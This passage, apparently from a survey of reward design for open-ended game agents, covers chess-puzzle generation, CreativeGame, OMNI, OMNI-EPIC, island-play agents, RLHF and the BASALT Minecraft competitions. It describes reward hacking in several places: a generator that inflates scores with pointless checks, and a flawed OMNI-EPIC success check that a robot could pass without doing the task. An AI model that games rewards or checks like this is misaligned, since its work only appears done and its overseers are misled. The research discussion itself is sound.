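Each of these tasks has a clear success condition, which determines which episodes GPT-4 studies. If the goal is to build an original house, no such condition identifies the failures. The designer could label dull builds as failures, but a 32-step record would rarely show what was wrong with them. Li and colleagues note that even in the diamond search, a record this short can miss slow failures such as walking in circles.

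### Formulas for a creative chess puzzle

Feng and colleagues built the reward for their chess-puzzle generator from qualities that a program can calculate. The reward is for composing puzzles, so it does not teach an agent to play chess creatively.

The reward tests whether a puzzle's solution is unique and counter-intuitive. A solution counts as unique if the best move's chance of winning is at least 0.5 higher than the second-best move's. A position with chances of 0.95 and 0.60 fails because the gap is only 0.35.

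The score for counter-intuitiveness depends mostly on how deeply the chess program Stockfish has to search before it finds the right move. A smaller term lowers the score if the solution captures a lot of material, since players look at captures first. The researchers chose the weights using 84 positions that people had sorted into counter-intuitive and ordinary. On 41 new positions, the formula's ranking had an average precision of 0.74, compared with 0.38 for ranking by uniqueness alone. A perfect score of 1 would mean that every counter-intuitive position ranked ahead of every ordinary one.

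The novelty filters and the ban on extra pieces dealt with two kinds of reward hacking, but a third was harder to rule out. The generator made positions in which the losing side could give a series of pointless checks. The checks forced Stockfish to search longer, which raised the score without making the puzzle more interesting. To keep positions realistic, the researchers also penalised the generator for moving too far from its starting model and mixed good puzzles from real games into its training.

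The reward has no term for beauty. Feng and colleagues used separate programs to detect themes that players admire, such as sacrifices, and then had experienced players choose the best puzzles for a booklet. Eight chess experts rated ten puzzles from each of four sources, on a scale from 0 to 3:

| Source | Creativity | Fun | Counter-intuitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games on the website Lichess | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 |
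| Generator, chosen by formula | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| Chess books | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 |
| Booklet, chosen by people | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 |

All 40 puzzles had passed both tests, so apart from the novelty filters the reward would score them equally, but the experts clearly rated them differently. The generator's puzzles beat those from the books only after people had chosen among them, and their lead in creativity is small given that there were only ten puzzles per source. The booklet's puzzles also came from several generators, so human selection may not explain the whole gap between the second row and the last.

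Three well-known authors on chess, Amatzia Avni, Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler, then reviewed the booklet. According to *Evaluating In Silico Creativity*, all three admired a puzzle in which White offers both rooks and then makes a quiet queen move into the corner, but otherwise they highlighted different puzzles. Levitt thought the endgame compositions showed potential but were not yet good enough to win prizes. The reviewers also found some positions trivial or unrealistic, and felt the puzzles lacked the depth of traditional endgame studies.

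The reviewers' praise is informative but not fully independent of the formula, because Feng and colleagues set the formula's weights using positions drawn partly from books by Avni and Levitt. The reviewers were therefore partly judging how well the system had learned their own idea of a creative puzzle.

### CreativeGame's seven terms

In *CreativeGame*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which language models write small browser games and then revise them. It also rewards making something, here a game, and the reward does not measure how anyone plays it.

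The researchers could have asked a language model to rate each game's creativity out of 10, but they give three reasons against relying on that. Models tend to answer 7 whatever the game is like. A rise from 7 to 8 is hard to distinguish from noise. And a system that optimises the rating may produce games that sound creative in a description but play like existing ones. They therefore gave the rating a small part in a longer formula:

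$$R = 0.20M + 0.25S + 0.20N + 0.15L + 0.10T - 0.15C - 0.10G$$

- $M$ measures how far the game contains the mechanics, or rules of play, that the system planned.
- $S$ measures how much the mechanics changed from the previous version.
- $N$ measures how new the mechanics are, compared with an archive of 774.
- $L$ is the language model's creativity rating, rescaled as (rating − 3)/7.
- $T$ is the result of technical tests of whether the game runs.
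- $C$ is a penalty for changes that only affect appearance.
- $G$ is a penalty for missing basics, such as a way for the player to control the game.

The system then multiplies the total by 0.25 if a basic playability score is below 0.6, and by 0.5 if the game fails its technical test.

Suppose the system makes two new versions of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird through gaps. In the first, a clean pass through a gap changes where the next gap appears. The second has new colours but keeps the old rules. The language model rates both 7, so $L$ is 4/7, or 0.57, for each. The other values here are invented for illustration.

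| Term | Weight | New rule | New colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M$ | 0.20 | 0.8 | 1 |
| $S$ | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0 |
| $N$ | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $L$ | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| $T$ | 0.10 | 0.9 | 1 |
| $C$ | −0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| $G$ | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **0.59** | **0.24** |

The formula gives different scores to two games that the language model rated the same. Raising the first game's rating to 8 would add only 0.02 to its score. If that game failed its technical test, the gate would cut its score to about 0.29, close to that of the recoloured version.

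Ma and colleagues report an average creativity rating of about 7.0 across their games. That fits their complaint about models, but they don't show how the ratings were spread, and a mixture of 4s and 10s could have the same average. They also didn't check the ratings against human judgments.

The formula has had little testing. In the four series of games the researchers describe, later versions introduce new rules, and one is a Flappy Bird variant much like the one above. But the researchers did not compare the formula with a plain creativity rating or ask players which games they enjoyed. A new rule can work as planned and still make a game tedious, and none of the formula's seven terms directly measures tedium.

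### What a single score leaves out

Pretrained models are most useful for judgments that many people share and have written down or filmed. Llama 2 could identify an open door as promising, and MineCLIP could recognise a hole. Both save the designer from writing a separate rule for every event.

However, a model that has learned what usually goes with a phrase may give typical examples higher scores. For "build a house", MineCLIP would probably score a plain cottage higher than the boat-roofed house, because the cottage resembles more of the houses on YouTube. Most players might still find the boat-roofed house more creative. The designer can limit this bias by using the model only to check that a build is a house, and measuring novelty separately.

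Scores also hide differences in quality. A model can give two unequal builds the same 7 out of 10, and the chess reward treats 40 puzzles of unequal quality alike. Asking the model to compare the two builds, as in Motif, at least prevents it from giving both the same score.

Fitting a reward model to comparisons can make strong disagreement look the same as indifference. Suppose half the players on a server strongly prefer the boat-roofed house and the other half strongly prefer the cottage. The model predicts a 50% chance of each being chosen, so $r(a) = r(b)$. It would also give equal rewards to two sheds that nobody can tell apart, because Motif's training treats an answer of "neither" as a 50% chance for each. Averaging would likewise hide the disagreement among the three chess reviewers, who mostly chose different favourites.

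A designer who wants to keep such differences can train several reward models, each with a prompt that describes a different taste, much as Klissarov and colleagues produced separate agents for gold and for combat. One agent might learn to build for players who like strange houses, and another for those who like cottages. The designer would still have to ask both groups whether they enjoy the results.

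## Choosing goals for play

A designer who trains a separate agent for each taste still has to express each taste as a single reward. The designer could instead generate many goals, each with its own reward, and use the choice of goals to capture what makes play worthwhile. Suppose a player decides to cross a village by jumping from roof to roof. A program can easily check whether the player succeeded, even though it would be hard to write a formula for why the idea is fun.

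During training, the agent sees its current goal $g$ along with the game and earns reward only for that goal. Training then aims to increase

$$J(\pi) = \sum_g p(g)\, J_g(\pi)$$

where $J_g(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the reward for goal $g$, and $p(g)$ is the share of training episodes that use that goal. If 90 of 100 equally common goals are to collect different amounts of dirt, the agent spends 90% of its training episodes on dirt, however well the designer has written the rewards.

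### Goals as programs

In 2025, Todd, Chu and colleagues, in *Novel Goal Creation and Evaluation in Open-Ended Games*, collected goals that people might set themselves in Minecraft and translated many of them into short programs. One person suggested jumping from a mountain into a body of water. In plain pseudo-code, the program for that goal is:

```
GOAL: jump from a mountain into water
  START       the agent is in a mountain biome
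  THROUGHOUT  the agent is not touching the ground
  END         the agent is on water
```

The program checks a recording of play, and the agent can earn a reward when the recording meets all three conditions. If the reward depended only on the final state, an agent that waded in from the beach could earn the same reward as one that dived. The conditions are still too loose, because an agent could meet them by hopping into a mountain pond.

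Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, had earlier used this approach for games with points. They showed people a virtual child's bedroom full of toys and asked each person to invent a game for one player. They then translated 98 of the games by hand into programs with up to four parts:

- **Setup** (optional): how to prepare the room, such as putting the bin on the bed.
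- **Preferences:** what the player should do, such as throwing a ball so that it lands in the bin.
- **Scoring:** how many points each success earns.
- **Ending** (optional): when the game is over.

The games combined common sense with invention. Players threw balls and stacked blocks, but no game involved stacking balls. Five patterns made up almost half of all the pieces in the programs, but half of the 126 patterns appeared only once.

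The researchers used these games to build a generator of new ones. It scores each candidate game $g$ with a *fitness function*:

$$f(g) = \theta \cdot \phi(g)$$

Here $\phi(g)$ is a list of 89 features of the program, such as its size, whether any condition is redundant and how closely its parts are related. The weights $\theta$ determine how much each feature counts. To learn them, the researchers made damaged copies of the human games by replacing random pieces of their programs and chose weights that scored the originals higher than the copies. The generator then used MAP-Elites to keep the fittest game of each kind.

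One hundred people rated human and generated games on seven qualities without knowing which were which, giving 892 evaluations in total. Generated games of the same kind as a human game got similar ratings to the human games on all seven qualities. People found generated games of kinds that no person had invented harder to understand, less fun to play and less human-like than the human games. One of these combined throwing golf balls with placing blocks, and the two parts did not seem to belong to the same game. The raters often disagreed, so the study might have missed small differences between the human games and generated games of the same kind.

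People also rated games with higher fitness as more fun but less creative. Davidson and colleagues think the fitness function gives its highest scores to the most typical games. A designer who selects goals for being human-like may therefore get enjoyable but ordinary ones. The researchers did not train agents on the programs, so the study does not show how agents would exploit them.

### The goals people set in Minecraft

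Todd and colleagues asked 50 people to suggest five Minecraft goals each, then write a more complicated, difficult or interesting version of each goal. This produced 444 usable goals, and 107 other people rated 150 of them.

Raters found building goals much more interesting, creative and fun than other goals, and thought they would teach a player more about the game. People who had played Minecraft in the past year suggested building goals more often, and crafting goals less often, than people who had not.

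Raters found the more complicated versions more creative, interesting and difficult, but not significantly more fun. Designers therefore can't assume that players will enjoy goals more as they get harder. Raters also preferred goals that resembled discussions on Reddit's Minecraft forum, which suggests that unfamiliar goals are not always more interesting.

The researchers could write programs for only 100 of the 150 goals, even though they had asked for goals with an objective measure of success. They could not write one for "build a house", because Minecraft has no definition of a house. A designer could require walls, a roof and a door, but an agent would then tend to build the simplest hut that passed. Programs work well for goals such as jumping, crafting and reaching places, but many building goals also need a judge.

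### OMNI's two filters

Once a designer can generate goals in large numbers, many of them will be trivial variations. Rewarding learning progress does not remove these, because an agent can keep improving at collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, therefore added a language model's judgment of which tasks are interesting. Their method has three steps:

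1. Track the agent's success rate on each task with a fast-moving average and a slow-moving one. Give more weight to tasks where the two differ, because the agent is improving at them or forgetting them.
2. Tell a language model which tasks the agent already does well, and ask which of the others people would find interesting.
3. Multiply the weight of every boring task by 0.001.

If $q(g)$ is the weight from the first step, the chance of practising task $g$ is

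$$p(g) = \frac{m(g)\,q(g)}{\sum_{g'} m(g')\,q(g')}$$

with $m(g) = 1$ for interesting tasks and 0.001 for boring ones. Suppose the agent is improving equally fast at 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones. Without the language model, it spends 14% of its practice on the interesting tasks. With it, the share is 15/15.09, or 99.4%.

The researchers tested this in Crafter with survival removed, so the agents did not have to find food or deal with enemies. The interesting tasks were the 15 achievements unrelated to survival. The 90 boring tasks were repetitions of these, such as collecting between two and ten pieces of wood. The researchers also added 1,023 tasks to represent tasks far beyond the agent's abilities, and counted every attempt at one as a failure.

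The table shows typical results after 100 million steps. A task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20% of the time.

| Way of choosing tasks | Tasks learned, out of 105 | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 78% |

OMNI's agents also learned more of the boring tasks, although they rarely practised them. An agent that can reliably find one tree has probably learned most of what it needs to collect ten pieces of wood.

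The test of interest was fairly easy because the researchers had decided in advance that repetitions were boring, and their prompt included examples of how to choose. GPT-3 did almost as well as a filter they had built to give the right answers. It also worked when the boring tasks were combinations of other tasks or the same tasks in different words. This shows that a language model can identify redundant tasks, but not whether it can predict which of two quite different activities players would prefer.

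Removing the need to survive also made the problem simpler than a Minecraft designer's, because OMNI's agents never had to abandon an interesting goal to avoid starving.

### OMNI-EPIC

OMNI's Crafter agents chose from a fixed list. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had language models invent the tasks and write the code for the worlds in which agents attempt them. The system works in a loop:

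1. A language model reads descriptions of several similar tasks from an archive, including ones that agents failed to learn, and proposes a new one.
2. A language model writes a program that builds the world, calculates the reward and checks for success.
3. A further check compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it is not interestingly different.
4. An agent trains on the task, starting from a policy that has already learned a similar one.
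5. If the agent succeeds, the task joins the archive. If it fails, the language model revises the task, and after several failures the archive records it as too hard.

In one run, agents learned 16 tasks and failed six, and the system discarded one as uninteresting. After an agent had learned to cross a bridge with moving segments, the system combined the moving segments with the gaps from another bridge. An agent later failed to push a box onto a moving platform, and the platform tasks that followed did not involve pushing.

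Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with one version that had no archive and another that did not require tasks to be interesting. The full system produced a significantly wider range of tasks. It also produced more tasks that counted as new, learnable and interesting, but a language model decided which ones were interesting, so the judge was again similar to the one that had guided the system.

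The success check is separate from the reward, so the agent does not train on it directly, but a language model writes both, and they can contain the same mistake. For one task, the system described a robot clearing a construction site by picking up debris and putting it into bins. In the code, a piece counts as picked up when the robot touches it and as placed when the piece touches the right bin. A robot could therefore pass by pushing each piece against the outside of its bin and driving back to the starting point. The task came from a run without training, so no agent had the chance to exploit this flaw.

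In a study with 50 people, human judgments of whether agents had completed their tasks matched the automatic checks 72.7% of the time. The study did not measure whether the tasks were interesting.

### Whether models know what people find fun

*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It compares language models with more than 450 people on 121 two-player board games, most of them new variants of tic-tac-toe. About 20 people had rated how fun each game would be from its description, before playing it, and the researchers asked each model the same question 20 times.

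Models that reasoned in writing before answering generally came closer to the average human rating than models that answered without doing so. But among the reasoning models, up to GPT-5, more advanced ones were not consistently closer. Where the researchers could read the reasoning, it almost always covered how challenging and strategically rich a game was. Models differed more in how often their reasoning covered a game's balance, which came up in 48% of one model's answers and 86% of another's. Most models' ratings also failed to reflect a split over one game, which some people expected to be fun and others did not.

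The human ratings came from *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), which also tried to predict them by having simple computer players play each game. Measurements from this simulated play predicted the fun ratings better than most language models did, though OpenAI's o1 was a partial exception. A designer could therefore test a goal that has clear rules with simulated players, as well as asking a language model about it.

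Gangloff found a similar reason to combine methods in his study of mathematicians. A language model given both a theorem and its proof was about as good as simple measurements at predicting which theorems mathematicians single out, and combining the two worked better than using the model alone. The model did better than the measurements only on curated lists of theorems. Gangloff attributes this to the model having learned about results that people already teach and celebrate. If the same is true of games, a language model may favour famous Minecraft goals, such as defeating the ender dragon, over equally good ones that nobody has written about.

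### Thirteen agents on an island

A language-model agent can also set its own goals. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours each. The island had hills of different heights, 12 cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents received text descriptions of the objects, and could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw things. They had no task, score or reward.

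Every hour, the researchers' software restored the island and started a new session. The agent kept only the notes and programs it had saved. Whenever it stopped, the software automatically prompted it to continue doing whatever it wanted.

The agents built towers, climbed hills, laid out pictures with the cubes and tested the island's physics. They also made up versions of basketball, bowling and juggling, and sometimes rested. They started from identical conditions but soon diverged. One spent most of its time drawing figures on the ground, including a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat. It never climbed a hill, because it had wrongly noted that jumping was useless for climbing.

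Cloos and colleagues looked for four signatures of play, based on many of the same writers as the earlier criteria:

- **Self-made rules:** one agent arranged eight cubes in a ring and tried to go all the way round without touching the ground.
- **Repetition with variation:** an agent began with simple throwing and catching, then added greater heights, timing rules and more objects.
- **Make-believe:** an agent laid out a clock face and, at four o'clock, stood in the position of the hour hand.
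- **Activity for its own sake:** an agent discovered that its record of 50 juggling catches had not involved real catches, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

A language model then scored episodes for these signatures, counting only those with visible actions on the island. Over ten hours, agents built on Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as those built on Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The scoring model was another Claude model, so ratings from people would be useful independent evidence. The signatures describe behaviour and do not show whether the agents enjoyed anything.

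### What the agents learned

The researchers then gave each of the 13 agents an hour on each of four goals and compared them with 13 new agents that had never seen the island.

| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Put objects on the highest hill | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
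| Throw a block onto that hill without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar heights | Similar heights |

The underlying model did not change during the 30 hours, so what the agents learned must have been stored in their notes. The researchers confirmed this by editing the notes. The island had only enough cubes for two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard produced more cubes. When the researchers erased one agent's notes on this technique, its average fell from six towers to two. Another agent's notes falsely said that it had to stack blocks by throwing them, and it built taller towers after the researchers erased this.

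Six agents also discovered that a block flies much higher if they throw it mid-jump. The island's designers had not known this was possible.

These tests show that undirected activity can teach useful skills. The comparison agents had no experience at all, so the tests don't show whether play teaches better than other uses of the time. A group that spent 30 hours systematically testing every object, or working through goals from a system like OMNI, would make a fairer comparison.

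### How much the persona and training data specify

The agents had no assigned task, but a persona file described them as naturally curious and easily bored, with a love of exploring and learning. The instructions therefore contained part of the value the researchers were looking for.

To test how much this mattered, the researchers ran five more agents without the file and with much shorter instructions. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. With only five runs, they could have missed a moderate effect, but the file was evidently not necessary for varied play.

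The persona file wasn't sufficient either, since five agents built on GPT-5.5 and five built on Kimi K2.6 had the same file and did far less. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents recorded making a pattern on the ground. Each model ran inside its own company's coding assistant, so the difference could come from the model, the assistant or both.

Other parts of the set-up encouraged activity. Even without the persona file, the agents had memory files with instructions to record events and useful techniques. The hourly restarts also helped, because the researchers had found that agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. The designers had also stocked the island with things to climb, stack and throw.

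Human training data probably supplied much of the rest. Nothing on the island suggests bowling, the constellation Orion or a heart-shaped memorial to a lost ring, but people have written about all of these. Cloos and colleagues argue that memorised examples cannot fully explain the behaviour, because the agents learned new facts about an unfamiliar world. That is a good argument about the agents' discoveries, such as the mid-jump throw, but a weaker one about their choice of activities, which closely resembles what people do with blocks and balls.

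A pretrained model can give an agent a broad sense of what is worth doing without a reward formula, but the designer gets whatever preferences the model already has. To test whether a persona description can change those preferences, the designer could tell some agents that they love architecture and others that they love exploring caves, then compare how they spend their time.

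## Learning the reward from human feedback

A designer can learn the reward from people to teach an agent something more specific than a pretrained model's preferences, such as what the players on one server admire. These people can demonstrate good play, compare examples of the agent's play, or build alongside the agent while it infers what they want.

### Demonstrations

In *imitation learning*, a network learns to predict what a person did in each situation, and the agent does what the network predicts, so no reward is needed. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that would make the person's choices good, and the designer trains the agent on that reward. For example, if players walk past exposed coal to reach a hilltop before they start building, the method might infer that they value a view. The agent could then look for high ground in a landscape that no demonstration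 covered.

Demonstrations are especially useful for steps that pay off late. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) discusses the Minecraft model that OpenAI trained to imitate videos of human players. Habits the agent learned from people, such as keeping tools it would need later, often helped when its rewards were sparse or misleading. With further training on rewards, the agent could still fall into a crafting shortcut that led to failure. This was less likely in a version that had learned only from the first few minutes of play, when people consistently make crafting tables and simple tools. A designer who wants good architecture would need different recordings, since few players finish an impressive house that early.

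Imitation has two main weaknesses. Small mistakes can take the agent into situations that no recording covers, where it makes more mistakes. Imitation also requires people to demonstrate what they want, but many players who couldn't build a cathedral can tell which of two they like better.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents from such comparisons. A person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one, calls them equal, or says that they can't be compared. A reward model then learns to predict these choices. It gives a reward to each step, and $R(\sigma)$ is the total for clip $\sigma$. The *Bradley-Terry model*, which Motif applied to a language model's choices, turns two totals into a probability that the person prefers the first clip:

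$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{R(\sigma^1)} + e^{R(\sigma^2)}}$$

If the clips have total rewards of 2 and 1, the predicted preference for the first is $e^2/(e^2 + e^1)$, or 73%. Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 102 and 101 also give 73%.

Training penalises the reward model by $-\ln$ of the probability it gave to the person's choice. If the person picks the first clip, the penalty is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$. If they pick the second, it is $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$, and training moves the two totals closer together or reverses their order. As in Motif, a tie counts as half a vote for each option. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to 71% and limits how much a single careless answer can distort the rewards.

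Three processes run side by side throughout training:

1. The agent plays, and a standard learning algorithm trains it on the current reward model.
2. A person compares pairs of clips from the agent's recent play.
3. The reward model learns from all the comparisons so far.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

With this method, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it. The training took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. Another simulated robot learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons, and an agent in the driving game Enduro learned to keep level with other cars after about 1,300.

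In 2017, these behaviours were much more complex than any that agents had previously learned from human feedback. The backflip shows that people can train an agent to do something they can recognise but would struggle to describe in a formula. It is weaker evidence about matters of taste, because the researchers gave the feedback themselves and had a clear idea of what a backflip should look like.

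People had to keep giving feedback as the agent improved. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, one agent in Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and its rallies went on indefinitely. The reward model was trained only on early play, so it captured only part of the aim. In Minecraft, judgments about a beginner's dirt huts would likewise be little help in deciding which of two castles is better.

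Clip length is a greater obstacle for building. The clips lasted one or two seconds, which is long enough to show a flip, and people took three to five seconds to answer. Two seconds of Minecraft might show a player placing a few blocks. A designer could ask people to compare finished houses instead, but each answer would take longer. Like a single score for a whole game, it also would not show which steps led to the preference.

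### Four Minecraft tasks without a reward

In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) proposed a contest to test such methods on tasks with no obvious reward formula. They wanted an open world because agents can do well in many standard games without being told the goal, as curiosity-trained agents had shown in Atari games.

Each task came with a written description and recordings of people doing it:

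- **Cave:** find a cave without digging down from the surface.
- **Waterfall:** build a beautiful waterfall in the mountains, then take a scenic picture of it.
- **Animal pen:** build a pen next to a village house and get at least two animals of the same kind into it, without harming the village.
- **House:** build a new house in the style of the village, without harming the village, and then show it from all sides.

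Under the proposal, judges would consider both whether the agent had made a waterfall and how attractive the picture was. This makes the waterfall task one of the few tests of Minecraft agents that explicitly assess beauty.

Teams could train their agents however they liked. Judges then watched videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same world and chose the one that had done better.

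The organisers turned these choices into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft developed for online games. TrueSkill gives each player an estimated skill and an uncertainty for that estimate. A win raises the winner's estimate and lowers the loser's, more so if the win is surprising. Each result also reduces the uncertainty. With commonly used settings, two new players both start at 25 with an uncertainty of 8.3. After one match without a draw, the winner has about 29.2 and the loser 20.8, and both uncertainties fall to 7.2. A draw brings the estimates of two unequal players closer together.

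For each task, the organisers subtracted the average skill from each agent's skill and divided the result by the standard deviation or 1, whichever was larger. The minimum of 1 kept small differences in skill from becoming large differences in score. An agent's final score was its average over the four tasks. A score of 0 therefore means average for that group of competitors, so scores from different years are not comparable.

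### The 2021 competition

*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the leading team, KAIROS, scored 0.67. Its agent combined hand-written scripts with learned parts. One network learned to move around from recordings of human players, and another learned to recognise features such as caves, mountains and animals from about 82,000 labelled images. Scripts handled most of the rest. KAIROS scored 2.81 on the waterfall task, where no other team scored above 0.21, and also won a prize for the most human-like behaviour.

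The second-place team, obsidian, scored 0.61 using only a form of inverse reinforcement learning and a network with memory. The memory helped its agent stay near a finished waterfall and take the picture instead of wandering off. The organisers' plain imitation agent scored −0.21. The top three teams' scores were close enough that a second round of judging might have changed their order. No team made much progress on the house-building task.

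The third-place team, NotYourRL, scored 0.55 and tried to learn a reward from comparisons. It had no time to collect human judgments, so it generated preference labels with three rules: a clip of a person beats a clip of the agent, the agent beats random play, and a later clip in an episode beats an earlier one. The reward model predicted these labels more than 80% of the time on all four tasks, but training on it did not visibly improve the agent. The team submitted an agent trained by imitation instead.

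The team suggested that the good and bad examples were easy to tell apart but contained too little information about the task. For example, a model can distinguish a person from a random agent by how smoothly the camera moves, without learning anything about waterfalls. A designer should therefore test a reward model on difficult comparisons, such as those between two competent builds.

### The 2022 competition

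In 2022, the organisers gave teams OpenAI's imitation model, which could already move around Minecraft, and over 600 hours of recordings of the four tasks. This time 63 teams took part. The organisers also included two expert human players in the judging. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report the following scores:

| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
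|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite (third) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Plain imitation | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

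The winner, GoUp, again combined scripts with learned parts. Its agent walked around using OpenAI's model and found caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops using trained image detectors. Once it had found a place for the house, it followed prewritten sequences of actions to build the pillars, walls and doors. UniTeam's agent searched the recordings for the situation most like its own and copied what the person had done there.

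Two other teams, KAIROS and KABasalt, built their methods around human comparisons. They won research prizes but scored −0.36 and −0.38, slightly below plain imitation. The rules limited final training to four days, with at most ten hours of human feedback, for all four tasks together. Within those limits, writing down what people know about building worked better than learning it from their judgments.

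The judging was more informative than in 2021, when 80% of answers were draws. In 2022, draws still made up 28% of answers for the cave, 31% for the waterfall, and 44% each for the pen and the house. The 2022 results come from 3,049 answers by 65 online workers, who had to pass a test of basic Minecraft knowledge and explain each choice.

A designer who wants creative building should be cautious about the success of scripts, because judges compared each agent's house with another agent's, not with the same agent's earlier houses. An agent that always builds the same well-built house could therefore do well.

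### Minecraft agents since 2022

Agents have since become much better at Minecraft tasks with clear outcomes. *GROW* (2026) evaluated a vision-language agent on more than 800 tasks. It raised the best average success rate from 50.4% to 59.6% on tasks that mainly involve acting in the world, from 39.1% to 68.4% on tasks that use the game's menus, such as crafting and smelting, and from 39.2% to 49.0% on combat tasks. Agents have also beaten the game, according to the title of *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026). Players usually take beating the game to mean killing the ender dragon.

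The 2022 scores are therefore a poor guide to what current agents can do. Finding a cave or penning two animals is easy compared with finishing the game. But the game has a definite end, and reaching it doesn't depend on whether people like how the agent's buildings look. Better skills make a beautiful waterfall easier to build once the agent knows what people find beautiful.

### When the judges disagree

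People may not agree on what is beautiful. Shah, Wild and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with recommendation systems in their proposal: learning from feedback can match one person's judgments but can't settle reasonable disagreements between people.

The Bradley-Terry model treats such disagreements as noise. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) states the underlying assumption that every option has one true value and judges differ only through a random bias. This is reasonable if people sometimes misread a clip, but less so if their tastes differ.

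Suppose half the judges rank a cottage first, a plain hut second and a boat-roofed house third, and the other half rank them in the opposite order. The judges are then evenly split on every pair and, as in Motif, an even split gives equal rewards. The hut is nobody's favourite, but it gets the same reward as either group's first choice. If the hut needs fewer blocks, even a tiny reward for saving time will lead the agent to build huts for everyone, and neither group will get the house it likes most.

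Unequal splits can have stranger results. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted rewards rank options by their *Borda count* if there are enough comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and the reward model is flexible enough. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to another option, averaged over all the others.

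Suppose 60% of judges rank the cottage first, the boat-roofed house second and a stone cube third. The other 40% rank the boat-roofed house first, the cube second and the cottage third. The middle column shows each build's average share of the votes.

| Build | Honest answers | Cottage fans exaggerate |
|---|---|---|
| Cottage | 60% | 60% |
| Boat-roofed house | 70% | 40% |
| Cube | 20% | 50% |

When the judges answer honestly, the boat-roofed house gets the highest reward, although 60% of them prefer the cottage to it. It wins because everyone prefers it to the cube. If the designer had left the cube out, the cottage would have won.

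The last column shows the result if the cottage fans falsely claim to prefer the cube to the boat-roofed house. The cottage now comes first, so they gain by lying. Siththaranjan and colleagues show more generally that judges can have an incentive to lie. A designer who lets rival groups of players train a shared agent should expect some of them to notice that lying can help them.

Borda counts also ignore how strongly people feel. If the cottage and the boat-roofed house are the only options, a 60% majority of judges who mildly prefer the cottage outvotes the 40% who love the other house.

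*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) connects Bradley-Terry rewards to Borda counts in the same way and adds that the result of training also depends on the starting model. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, but how much more depends on how likely they were at the start. An agent that learned mainly from videos of cottages may therefore keep building mostly cottages, even if the judges prefer something else.

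*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people's preferences can form cycles when different qualities decide different comparisons. A player might prefer a cottage to a tower because it is cosier, the tower to a boat-roofed house because it is taller, and the boat-roofed house to the cottage because it is more original. These preferences have no consistent ranking, so a reward that gives each building a single score cannot reproduce them.

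### Keeping different tastes apart

The simplest precaution is to record who gave each answer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes a proof that pairwise choices alone can't reveal the mix of tastes among judges, and that rankings of at least three options are necessary. In the hut example, two groups with opposite rankings split 50–50 on every pair, as does a crowd that answers at random. If each judge ranks all three builds, the two groups will produce only two of the six possible orders, while the random crowd will produce all six.

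A designer who has detected a split can preserve it in several ways. Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to predict a range of scores for each option instead of one number. Two sheds that nobody can tell apart would both have a narrow range, while a house that people love or hate would have a wide one. The researchers tested this on ratings of chatbot answers, where some judges looked for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The method detected the conflict without labels showing which group each rating came from.

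A wide range shows that people disagree, but not which house to build for whom. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) sorts judges into groups and fits a reward model to each, as a compromise between one model for everyone and one for each person. This would suit a server with a few distinct building styles.

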